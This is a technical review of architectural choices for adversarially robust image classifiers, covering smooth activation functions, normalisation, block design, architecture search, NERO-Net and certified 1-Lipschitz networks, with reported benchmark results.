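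Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, measured the two effects separately. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The network always used ReLU to compute its output, but when computing gradients they sometimes replaced ReLU's slope with that of Parametric Softplus, a smooth curve that lies close to it:

f(x) = (1/α) · log(1 + exp(αx)), with slope 1/(1 + exp(−αx)) and α = 10.

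This is the substitution that attackers make in BPDA, used here by the defender.

| Where the smooth slope replaced ReLU's | Clean | 200-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| building adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| updating parameters | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Replacing ReLU improved robust accuracy more than adding computation to ReLU training. With ReLU, a second attack step during training added only 0.6 points, and training for twice as long lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points. Using Parametric Softplus in both the forward and backward passes raised it to 38.7%. SiLU, which is x multiplied by the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−x)), raised it to 42.3%, with 69.7% clean accuracy.

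Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for this gain, because a smooth function also makes the tester's gradients more useful, whereas k-winners-take-all made them less useful. The size of the gain is less certain. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) put SiLU into a ResNet-50 and trained it with a faster one-step method. Accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 30.59% to 34.07%, a gain of 3.5 points instead of 9.3.

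On CIFAR-10, the benefit of smooth activation functions depends on the training recipe. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared ReLU with three smooth functions across many network sizes, after tuning weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the parameters during training) for each function. ReLU was better in most cases with 100 epochs of TRADES, but SiLU was better with 400 epochs and averaged weights. Smooth functions did well only when weight decay excluded the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers. Peng and colleagues reply that excluding them is the correct way to implement weight decay, so anyone testing SiLU should check this setting before attributing poor results to the function.

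Some designers let training adjust the shape of the activation function through one or two extra parameters. According to Peng and colleagues, Dai and colleagues found that parametric versions of SiLU made a WideResNet-28-10 more robust than plain SiLU, but made a ResNet-18 less robust. In Peng and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the two parametric versions reached 33.76% and 32.22% robust accuracy at 4/255, slightly below plain SiLU. At 8/255, the better of the two beat plain SiLU by 15.40% to 14.68%. RobustBench lists Dai and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, trained with about 6 million synthetic images, at 61.55%. Ordinary WideResNet-28-10s reach 61.04% with 1 million and 63.89% with 10 million, so these results show little sign of an advantage for the parametric version.

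### How sharply the activation function should bend

ReLU bends infinitely sharply at zero, while SiLU bends gently. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the best sharpness between the two. They measured sharpness by the function's maximum second derivative, which is 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU, another common smooth function. They trained networks using three families of functions with adjustable sharpness. One is x/(1 + exp(−αx)), a steeper SiLU with a maximum second derivative of α/2.

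Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose with sharpness at first, peaked when the maximum second derivative was between about 4 and 10, and then fell. This pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and with three methods of adversarial training. It also appeared in both a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28-10. The three families gave almost the same accuracy at equal sharpness up to about 15, which suggests that the exact formula matters little. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained with DAJAT, a method built around data augmentation:

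| Activation function | Maximum second derivative | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Steeper SiLU | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

The gain over ReLU is 3.4 points, but it would shrink to 2.3 if measured against a ResNet-18 from DAJAT's developers, which RobustBench lists at 52.48%. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once and reported the sharpness that worked best, so a lucky training run may explain some of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the other two families scored 54.57% and 54.49% at the same sharpness.

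Their explanation concerns the loss as a function of the network's parameters. Consider a network with one hidden layer, squared loss, output f and target y. Take a weight that multiplies an input x on its way to a hidden unit, let z be that unit's total input, and let w be the weight from the unit to the output. The loss then has this second derivative with respect to the first weight:

(w · σ′(z) · x)² + (f − y) · w · σ″(z) · x².

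The activation function's second derivative σ″ appears in the second term, multiplied by the network's error. A sharply bending function can therefore increase the loss's curvature around the final parameters, and earlier research associates such sharp minima with worse performance on new data. A function that bends too little leaves the network nearly linear and unable to fit the data well. Yu and colleagues found the lowest average curvature of the loss between 4 and 10, but they measured it in ordinarily trained networks, so the link to adversarial training is indirect.

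The ImageNet results don't fit this account. Xie and colleagues' Parametric Softplus has a maximum second derivative of 2.5, much closer to the recommended range than SiLU's 0.5, yet SiLU was 3.6 points more robust. SiLU also beat ReLU in both ImageNet studies but lost to it by 3.3 points in Yu and colleagues' table.

Part of the answer may be that sharpness depends on the rest of the network as well as the activation function. The steeper SiLU equals (1/α) · SiLU(αx), so a network that uses it can be rewritten exactly as an ordinary SiLU network, with scales and shifts α times larger in its normalisation layers and final weights α times smaller. Both networks can represent the same functions, so sharpness must work by changing which of them training finds. Weight decay pulls the scales towards zero, which would keep a SiLU network in its nearly linear region, and this could be why Huang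 and colleagues had to exempt the scales from it. Trying a steeper function adds almost no computation, but designers have no good reason yet to expect the range of 4 to 10 to hold on larger images.

### Batch normalisation and its alternatives

Normalisation layers keep the values inside a network on a steady scale. For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts the mean over a batch of training images, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. When the network is in use, batch normalisation uses averages stored during training, so the output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

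In adversarial training, adversarial images can produce different means and standard deviations from clean ones, so a network trained on both stores blended averages that fit neither exactly. One remedy is to keep separate statistics for clean and adversarial images. But inputs aren't labelled as clean or adversarial when the network is in use, so the designer has to choose one set for everything or add a detector, which an attacker can also target. The problem is smaller in training that updates the network only on adversarial images than in TRADES, which uses both kinds.

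Other methods compute their statistics from each image separately and store none. Group normalisation does this over groups of channels, and instance normalisation over single channels. Huang and colleagues trained the same network three times with each method. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.43% with batch normalisation and 49.34% with instance normalisation. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 16.25% and 8.18%. Clean accuracy there fell from 42.09% with batch normalisation to 17.25% with instance normalisation, so instance normalisation had evidently harmed learning in general. Group normalisation slightly outperformed batch normalisation under PGD on CIFAR-10 (55.82% to 55.36%), but batch normalisation ranked best overall, so these results give no reason to replace it in a residual network.

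### Squeeze-and-excitation blocks

A squeeze-and-excitation block lets a network strengthen or weaken whole channels depending on the image. It averages each channel over all positions, passes the averages through two small layers, and multiplies each channel by its resulting weight between 0 and 1. The first layer shrinks the list of averages by a factor r, the reduction ratio, so a smaller r gives the block more parameters.

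Huang and colleagues found that adding this block reduced robustness. In a network with 265 million parameters and r = 16, accuracy under the C&W attack fell from 55.07% to 54.52%. They suspected the block suppressed or amplified some channels too much, so they added a connection that carries the original values around it. With this residual version, accuracy rose to 55.95%.

Peng and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where the standard block with r = 4 raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 30.59% to 32.64%. They attributed the disagreement to the reduction ratio, r. *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, the supplement to their study, reports a test of this on CIFAR-10, in which a WideResNet-22-10 scored 48.38% under AutoAttack without the block, 49.13% with r = 4, 48.89% with r = 16 and 47.44% with r = 64.

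These scores support a small r, but they don't explain Huang and colleagues' result, because r = 16 still helped slightly. The two networks also differed in size, block type and training. All the CIFAR-10 differences are about a point or less, which is within sampling error, so only the ImageNet gain is large enough to influence a design. The block adds few operations per image (from 39.0 to 39.1 billion in Huang and colleagues' network), although it increased that network's parameters from 265 to 296 million.

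### The order and arrangement of layers

A block can apply its activation function after each convolution (post-activation) or before it (pre-activation). Huang and colleagues compared the two orders at many network sizes. Pre-activation made a substantial difference in the basic block, which has two 3×3 convolutions and is the standard choice in WideResNets. It mattered much less in the bottleneck block, which narrows the features with a 1×1 convolution, applies a 3×3 convolution and widens them again. When both blocks used pre-activation, the basic block was better in small networks and the bottleneck block was better in large ones.

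They then divided the convolution in the bottleneck block into smaller ones. Aggregated convolution runs these smaller convolutions side by side on different groups of channels. Hierarchical convolution also feeds each group's output into the next, so a single block combines information at several scales. The table shows how each change affected networks with 262 to 270 million parameters, trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10.

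| Block | Clean | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, pre-activation | 85.51% | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck, pre-activation | 85.47% | 55.07% |
| + aggregated convolution | 85.47% | 55.53% |
| + hierarchical convolution | 86.29% | 56.94% |
| + residual squeeze-and-excitation | 86.55% | 57.78% |

The total gain is 3.3 points with almost the same number of operations, and hierarchical convolution contributes the most. Wider filters brought no similar gain. Huang and colleagues tried sizes up to 9×9 and recommend 3×3.

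Some recent convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, use only one activation function per block instead of three. When Peng and colleagues removed activation functions from the blocks of a ResNet-50, accuracy under attack fell from 30.59% with three per block to an average of 29.00% with two and 24.84% with one.

### Combined redesigns, from ImageNet to the CIFAR-10 frontier

Peng and colleagues added their changes one at a time, starting with a new distribution of depth and width across the stages and a convolutional stem. They trained each version three times on ImageNet and tested it on the full validation set.

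| ResNet-50, changes added in order | Clean | Ten-step PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| + depth and width | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| + stem | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| + SiLU | 62.02% | 39.65% |

Standard deviations for accuracy under attack were at most about 0.3 points, so each step changed accuracy by much more than the variation between runs. SiLU added about as much at the end as it had on its own, while the gains from the other parts overlapped, including the 2.5 points that a change to the stem had added to the original network. With full adversarial training, the redesign raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 44.14% and its clean accuracy from 63.87% to 70.17%. The gain under attack is one of the largest effects of architecture in any matched comparison so far.

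On CIFAR-10, the gains shrink as training improves. The table gives AutoAttack scores at 8/255 for plain WideResNets and their redesigned counterparts.

| Redesign | Plain network | Extra training images | Plain | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | none, 100 epochs | 51.66% | 54.42% |
| Huang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | none, longer training | 57.50% | 59.39% |
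| Huang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real | 62.80% | 63.70% |
| Peng and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million synthetic | 61.66% | 65.11% |
| Peng and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 65.02% | 66.33% |
| Peng and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% | 71.07% |

The plain scores in the second and third rows come from other research groups, so the training recipes may differ in detail. The last row compares state-of-the-art models, and its gap of 0.38 points is well within sampling error. Their clean accuracy was also nearly the same, at 93.25% and 93.27%. Huang and colleagues' largest network shows a similar pattern. It beat a WideResNet-70-16 by 3.5 points after 100 epochs without extra data, but RobustBench lists it at 65.79% with extra real images, slightly below both plain WideResNet-70-16 models trained with such data.

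A redesigned block is therefore most useful for smaller networks, limited data or larger images. It can also save memory, but not computing. Huang and colleagues' largest network has 147 million parameters and the WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million, but both need about 39 billion operations per image. Networks with similar parameter counts can also need different amounts of computing. WideResNet-34-R, the network with a narrowed last stage, has about as many parameters as a WideResNet-34-12 but needs twice as many operations.

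### Searching for a robust architecture automatically

A designer can have a program search for a good combination of parts instead of testing them by hand. The designer first defines a search space of permitted layers and connections. The program then proposes candidates and scores each one with a quick estimate of robustness, since training every candidate adversarially would take too much computing. Finally, the designer trains the top-scoring candidate in full and tests it with a strong attack.

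Many searches use a cell-based space, in which the program designs one or two small cells that are repeated in a fixed layout to form the network. This keeps the search manageable but rules out unusual overall structures. Searches differ more in how they quickly estimate robustness. AdvRush favours candidates whose loss changes smoothly with the input, while R-NAS and RoCo-NAS test candidates on adversarial examples made in advance on another network.

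Huang and colleagues retrained three networks found by architecture search and a WideResNet-28-10 with the same TRADES recipe, three times each. All four need about 5 billion operations per image and have 32 to 37 million parameters. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 52.90% for AdvRush, 51.66% for the WideResNet, 51.37% for RACL and 47.48% for RobNet-large-v2. The searched networks differed by up to 5.4 points, so the choice of cell matters when size and computation are similar. But the best of them beat the WideResNet by only 1.2 points, and a hand-designed network from Huang and colleagues that needs similar computation beat AdvRush by 1.5 points.

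An architecture search can reject good candidates if it relies on misleading quick estimates. When Peng and colleagues trained many standard ImageNet networks with their fast one-step method, ShuffleNet V2 had 49.99% clean accuracy but only 0.01% under PGD at 2/255. A search that relied on this training would have discarded ConvNeXt-T, which scored 10.51% at 4/255 but reaches more than 40% under AutoAttack with a training recipe that suits it.

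### NERO-Net and robustness without adversarial training

In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) tried to find convolutional networks that resist attack after ordinary training alone. They reasoned that adversarial training during a search makes it hard to tell what the architecture itself contributes. Their evolutionary search started from NSGA-Net, a network from an earlier evolutionary search. It repeatedly made random changes to the best network so far and kept those that improved its score. Each of five runs evaluated 400 candidates on CIFAR-10, training each for at most 30 minutes.

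The score combined clean accuracy C with accuracy A under the one-step fast gradient sign method at 8/255, measured only on images that the candidate had classified correctly before the attack:

F = (1 + β²) · C · A / (C + β² · A), with β = 4.

A large β gives more weight to clean accuracy. The winning candidate had C = 87.49% and A = 33.25%, and its score of 0.798 is much closer to C than to A. Valentim and colleagues knew that the one-step attack was weak, but they chose it because a stronger one would have reduced nearly every candidate's accuracy under attack to zero, leaving the search no basis for choosing between them.

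After longer ordinary training, the winner reached 93.47% clean accuracy and 47.88% under the one-step attack, the 47% reported in the paper's abstract. Its accuracy fell to 0.13% under twenty-step PGD at the same budget. Valentim and colleagues write that calling the network robust would be misleading. The search had found an architecture that resists a single gradient step, but an attacker can easily take more steps.

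The abstract also gives 40% accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial training. This is not directly comparable with the 47%, which comes from a very different attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the one-step attack to 60.09% and under PGD from 0.13% to 44.69%. The table compares the winner with NSGA-Net, averaged over ten training runs. Like the figures above, the accuracies under attack cover only images the network classified correctly before the attack.

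| Training and test | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one-step attack | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Ordinary, twenty-step PGD | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Adversarial, twenty-step PGD | 50.75% | 44.69% |
| Adversarial, AutoAttack | 47.13% | 40.40% |

NERO-Net scores 33.96% under AutoAttack and NSGA-Net about 40%, counting all test images as RobustBench does. The search improved on its starting point under the attack it optimised for, but lost about 6 points under AutoAttack, which is the more important test. Its network is also eight times as large, with 26.7 million parameters instead of 3.4 million. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed a different training recipe, which is plausible but untested.

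NERO-Net did better in the ℓ2 norm. After adversarial training, it kept 70.98% of its correct answers under AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks at a budget of 0.5, compared with 60.79% for NSGA-Net. The search never used ℓ2 attacks, and nobody has shown which part of the architecture is responsible. Without adversarial training, NERO-Net scored 8.69% under twenty-step ℓ2 PGD, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

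## Limiting how fast the output can change with Lipschitz networks

The NERO-Net search produced a network that resisted one attack but failed against a stronger one. Any network tested only with attacks may fail in the same way. A designer can avoid this risk by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, so that a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the scores. For each prediction, the limit guarantees that no attack within a known distance of the input can change the result. These guarantees have usually come with lower clean accuracy, and most cover only very small changes to the input.

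### The margin certificate

Write F(x) for a network's logits and suppose that F is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, so that ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ for every change δ. Let y be the winning class and j any other. The gap F_y − F_j is the inner product of F with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the gap can change by at most √2·‖δ‖₂. If M is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits (the margin), no other class can overtake the winner within

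radius = M/√2, or M/(√2·L) for a network with Lipschitz constant L.

A margin of 0.5 guarantees that the prediction won't change within an ℓ2 distance of 0.354. For the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 36/255, or about 0.141, the same guarantee requires a margin of 0.2.

Computing this radius takes a single pass through the network. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that checking an ordinary ReLU network exactly is NP-complete, which rules it out for large models. The certificate shows only that the prediction is stable within the radius. A confidently wrong prediction stays wrong throughout it, so certified accuracy counts only correct predictions.

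### Why ordinary networks get useless certificates

A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known and small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, but this guaranteed that its prediction would not change within a distance of about 0.24.

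If a network applies its layers one after another, its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. After ordinary training, this product is usually very large. For example, twenty layers that can each double the length of a change give a bound of 2²⁰, or about a million. The guaranteed radius for a margin of 10 is then 0.000007, less than a five-hundredth of one brightness step.

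The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can overestimate how fast the output changes, because it multiplies the most that each layer can stretch a change, even if no single change is stretched that much by every layer. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long, and the last layer adds the two results, which can stretch a change by another factor of √2. The product is 2, although |x| never changes faster than x.

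The designer has to build a network with a small Lipschitz constant and then train it to produce large margins. A more accurate estimate of the constant wouldn't solve the problem, because the ResNet-56's decision boundary really was only 0.07 away. Computing the exact constant is also NP-hard in general.

### Building layers that respect the limit

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer with weight matrix W is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation divides W by an estimate of this norm. Power iteration produces the estimate by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that W stretches most. After normalisation, the layer no longer lengthens any vector, but it may severely shrink vectors in other directions. If each of twenty layers halves a signal, the signal ends up about a million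 times smaller, which leaves tiny margins and weak gradients.

Orthogonal layers avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector. A layer's weight matrix W must satisfy WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Most methods train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute W from it with a formula that always meets this condition. Two of them start from A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A.

- **Cayley layers** use W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) applied this to convolutions and reached 75.33% clean and 59.16% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255.
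- **Skew-orthogonal convolutions**, or SOC, use the matrix exponential W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, cut off after a few terms.
- **Block reflector layers**, or BRO, use W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. This reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves vectors perpendicular to that space alone, so no length changes. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. V can have few columns, which saves memory and computation, but one such layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix.

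Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) relax the orthogonality condition. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) divides each column i of θ by the square root of Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ, which is the column's squared length plus its overlap with every other column. If no columns overlap, each ends up with length 1 and the layer preserves lengths. Overlapping columns end up shorter than 1, which favors nearly perpendicular columns during training.

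Another option is to constrain a whole residual block. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) introduces convex potential layers (CPL), which compute x − (2/‖θ‖²)·θᵀσ(θx + b), where σ is ReLU. Each layer takes one step of gradient descent on a convex function, and the step is small enough that the layer never increases the distance between two inputs.

Cayley and BRO layers use the Fourier transform to make convolutions orthogonal, because making each small filter orthogonal doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. The transform turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. The layer applies its formula to each of those matrices and transforms the result back.

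The LipNeXt network uses no convolutions. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. The network therefore mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices and shifts a sixteenth of them by one position in each of four directions. Without any shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%, because information could no longer pass between positions. Shifting every channel reduced it to 67.4%.

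The optimiser keeps LipNeXt's matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one by exp(Δ) at every step, where Δᵀ = −Δ. Since Δ is small in a large network, the identity matrix plus the next two to four terms of the power series for exp(Δ) is usually accurate enough. The optimiser removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

These constructions don't cover standard transformers. Because attention weights depend on the input, an attention layer's output can change at an unlimited rate. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

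### Activations that sort

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it discards negative values and their gradients. A Lipschitz network can't compensate with larger weights, so most designs use an activation function that sorts its inputs. MaxMin, for example, groups the values into pairs and puts the larger value in each pair first. Reordering a vector doesn't change its norm, and the gradient also keeps its norm as it passes back through the activation.

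Sorting also fixes the |x| example. The first layer computes (x, −x)/√2, which has the same length as x. MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2. A last layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 returns exactly |x|, and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 1 instead of 2.

Instead of MaxMin, LipNeXt uses a function that takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged, which takes less computation. In its developers' tests, LipNeXt reached 73.2% certified accuracy with this function and 72.7% with MaxMin, a difference that could be due to chance. Residual blocks such as CPL can still use ReLU, because the direct connection carries the values that ReLU would remove.

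### Memory, speed and accuracy of the layers

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) compared the main constructions in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*. According to the summary *1-Lipschitz Layer Compared* (2024), a forward pass takes at most a constant factor more computation than one with an ordinary convolution. All the methods except CPL and SOC also require preparing the weights, which usually takes computation proportional to the cube of the number of channels. For Cayley layers and LOT, another orthogonal method, this computation also depends on image size, so they scale badly to large images.

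During training, the weights must be prepared again after every update. After training, a designer can usually compute the final weights once and store them. SOC is an exception because it applies its series to each input by running several convolutions in a row. Fourier-based layers can store their prepared weights but still have to transform every input and output.

Lai and colleagues compared the accuracy of different layers by swapping them into one architecture, LiResNet, and training every version with the same loss and 4 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. LiResNet normally uses ordinary convolutions with a penalty on their estimated norms. SLL combines the residual form of CPL with the rescaling of AOL.

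| Layer | Layers in backbone | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59 million | 85.7% | 76.4% | 52.2% |
| Cayley | 6 | 68 million | 86.7% | 77.7% | 54.3% |
| SLL | 12 | 83 million | 85.6% | 76.8% | 53.3% |
| SOC | 12 | 83 million | 86.6% | 78.2% | 54.1% |
| Norm penalty | 12 | 83 million | 86.7% | 78.1% | 54.2% |
| BRO | 12 | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |

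The last three and Cayley differ by at most 0.6 points at 36/255, well within the sampling interval of about ±1.1. LOT and Cayley had fewer layers because deeper versions would not fit in memory. LOT also ran out of memory in two of three smaller networks on Tiny-ImageNet, where SOC and BRO trained successfully.

The better layers differ little in accuracy, so a designer can choose among them mainly by how much computing they need. Network size probably affects accuracy more than the choice of layer does. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports that enlarging a 2019 design from 2.6 to 41.3 million parameters raised its certified accuracy by 6%, making it competitive with newer methods.

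These networks differ much more in speed than in accuracy. On a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, one pass through ImageNet took 5.3 minutes for a LiResNet with 51 million parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, a network built from BRO layers, with 86 million. A LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters took 8.9 minutes. Hu and colleagues attribute LipNeXt's speed to its simple matrix multiplications, which remain stable with 16-bit numbers. LiResNet sometimes overflowed at that precision, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which use more memory.

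### Training for large margins

An ordinary network can increase its margins by multiplying all its logits by a constant, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot, so its loss function has to reward margins large enough to give useful guarantees. A common choice subtracts an offset m from the correct class's logit, divides all the logits by a temperature t, and then applies cross-entropy. With m = √2·ε, the correct class's logit remains the highest after the subtraction only if its original lead was large enough to guarantee a radius of ε. At a higher temperature, the loss still rewards widening margins that are already large, which raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

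This trade-off can be large. A large AOL network trained without synthetic data reached 71.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. A LipNeXt with 256 million parameters had 13 points higher clean accuracy but almost 6 points lower certified accuracy at that radius.

Lai and colleagues introduced a loss that puts less weight on images whose margins are already large. On ImageNet, it raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Changing how the network reduces its resolution and then replacing the convolutions with BRO layers each added 0.5 points, less than half the gain from the loss.

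### The best models of 2025 and 2026

The models in the table were trained with synthetic images, except for LipNeXt on ImageNet. The BRONet and LipNeXt developers reported all the figures.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 83 million | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
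| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 83 million | 61.0% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 61.6% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 98 million | 50.9% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is within a point of the 93.68% that RobustBench lists for the best adversarially trained network. But the guarantee at 36/255 covers only very small changes. At 108/255, or about 0.42, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8%. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* cites an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 with 91.08% clean accuracy and 72.91% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The true difference may be smaller, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack and robust accuracy is an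 upper bound.

Much of LipNeXt's improvement is at small radii. On CIFAR-100, increasing the model from 256 to 512 million parameters added 4.0 points at a radius of 36/255 but only 0.7 at 72/255. Such an uneven gain is worth checking independently.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves certified accuracy by 3% over earlier work at a perturbation radius of 36/255, but this holds for models trained without synthetic images. LipNeXt leads BRONet trained with 2 million synthetic images by 0.5 points, which is within the sampling interval of about ±0.6 points for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. LipNeXt also has over twenty times as many parameters as BRONet. Its 4.7-point gain in clean accuracy is much more certain.

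At an ℓ2 radius of 1, LipNeXt reaches 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet, with 41.0% clean accuracy. A LiResNet reached 14.2% certified and 18.8% clean accuracy, but it had only 51 million parameters. Experiments on 400 ImageNet classes suggest that size explains a good part of the difference. Making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide, which multiplies the parameters by about sixteen, raised certified accuracy at this radius from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped up to 64 layers but not beyond.

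### When a certificate is wrong

The certificate assumes exact arithmetic and a correct Lipschitz constant, but computers round numbers and often use an estimate of the constant. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes the estimate too small and the certified radius too large. These errors multiply across layers. If each of twenty layers has a true norm of 1.01 instead of 1, the network's constant could be as high as 1.22 and the reported radii could be 22% too large.

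According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the original software for GloRo, a Lipschitz method that uses power iteration. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than could exist if the certificates were correct.

Some orthogonal layers have similar problems. SOC's shortened series can push a layer slightly above the limit, and Lai and colleagues found that LOT's approximation could break down with some starting weights even in 64-bit arithmetic. BRO's formula needs no iterative approximation. LipNeXt's guarantee depends on how close its matrices stay to orthogonal under approximate updates and low-precision training. Developers can reduce these risks by computing upper bounds on the norms of the final weights in high precision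 and by attacking the certified images. A successful attack inside a certified radius proves that the calculation contains an error.

### Whether the limit itself costs accuracy

Researchers disagree about why Lipschitz networks have tended to be less accurate. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that limiting the Lipschitz constant doesn't prevent a classifier from being accurate, and that the settings of the loss control the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Rescaling supports the first claim. Dividing all the logits of an L-Lipschitz network by L makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decisions, so its clean accuracy stays the same, but its margins become tiny.

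In 2025 work on adaptive orthogonal convolutions, one 1-Lipschitz network reached 91.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0% certified accuracy at 36/255. Another, trained for robustness, reached 74% clean and 64.3% certified accuracy. Both networks had the same Lipschitz limit, so the limit alone can't explain the second network's lower clean accuracy.

Even large margins are possible in principle on training data. For two classes of training images A and B, consider the score

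f(x) = ½·[distance from x to B − distance from x to A].

Each distance changes no faster than x does, so f is 1-Lipschitz. At any image in A, f equals half the distance to the nearest image in B. If images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, f classifies every training image correctly with a guaranteed radius above ε. But f assigns each new image to the class of its nearest training image, which works poorly for photographs. Learning a function that also works on new images is much harder than showing that a suitable function exists for the training set.

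Lipschitz networks have had difficulty fitting even their training data. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that the best Lipschitz methods tended to underfit rather than overfit, and *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) makes a similar observation. Lai and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. When the loss requires a margin τ, their bound on how flexibly an L-Lipschitz network can fit labels is proportional to L/τ, so a small Lipschitz constant restricts the network when the required margin is large.

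This is compatible with Béthune and colleagues' argument, because reducing L and τ by the same factor leaves the bound unchanged. A designer loses accuracy by requiring a large guaranteed radius, and would face some version of that trade-off with any method. But the constructions may reduce accuracy further. The theorems showing that these constructions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function cover only networks with a single output, and don't guarantee that a network of practical size can do so or that training will find the right weights.

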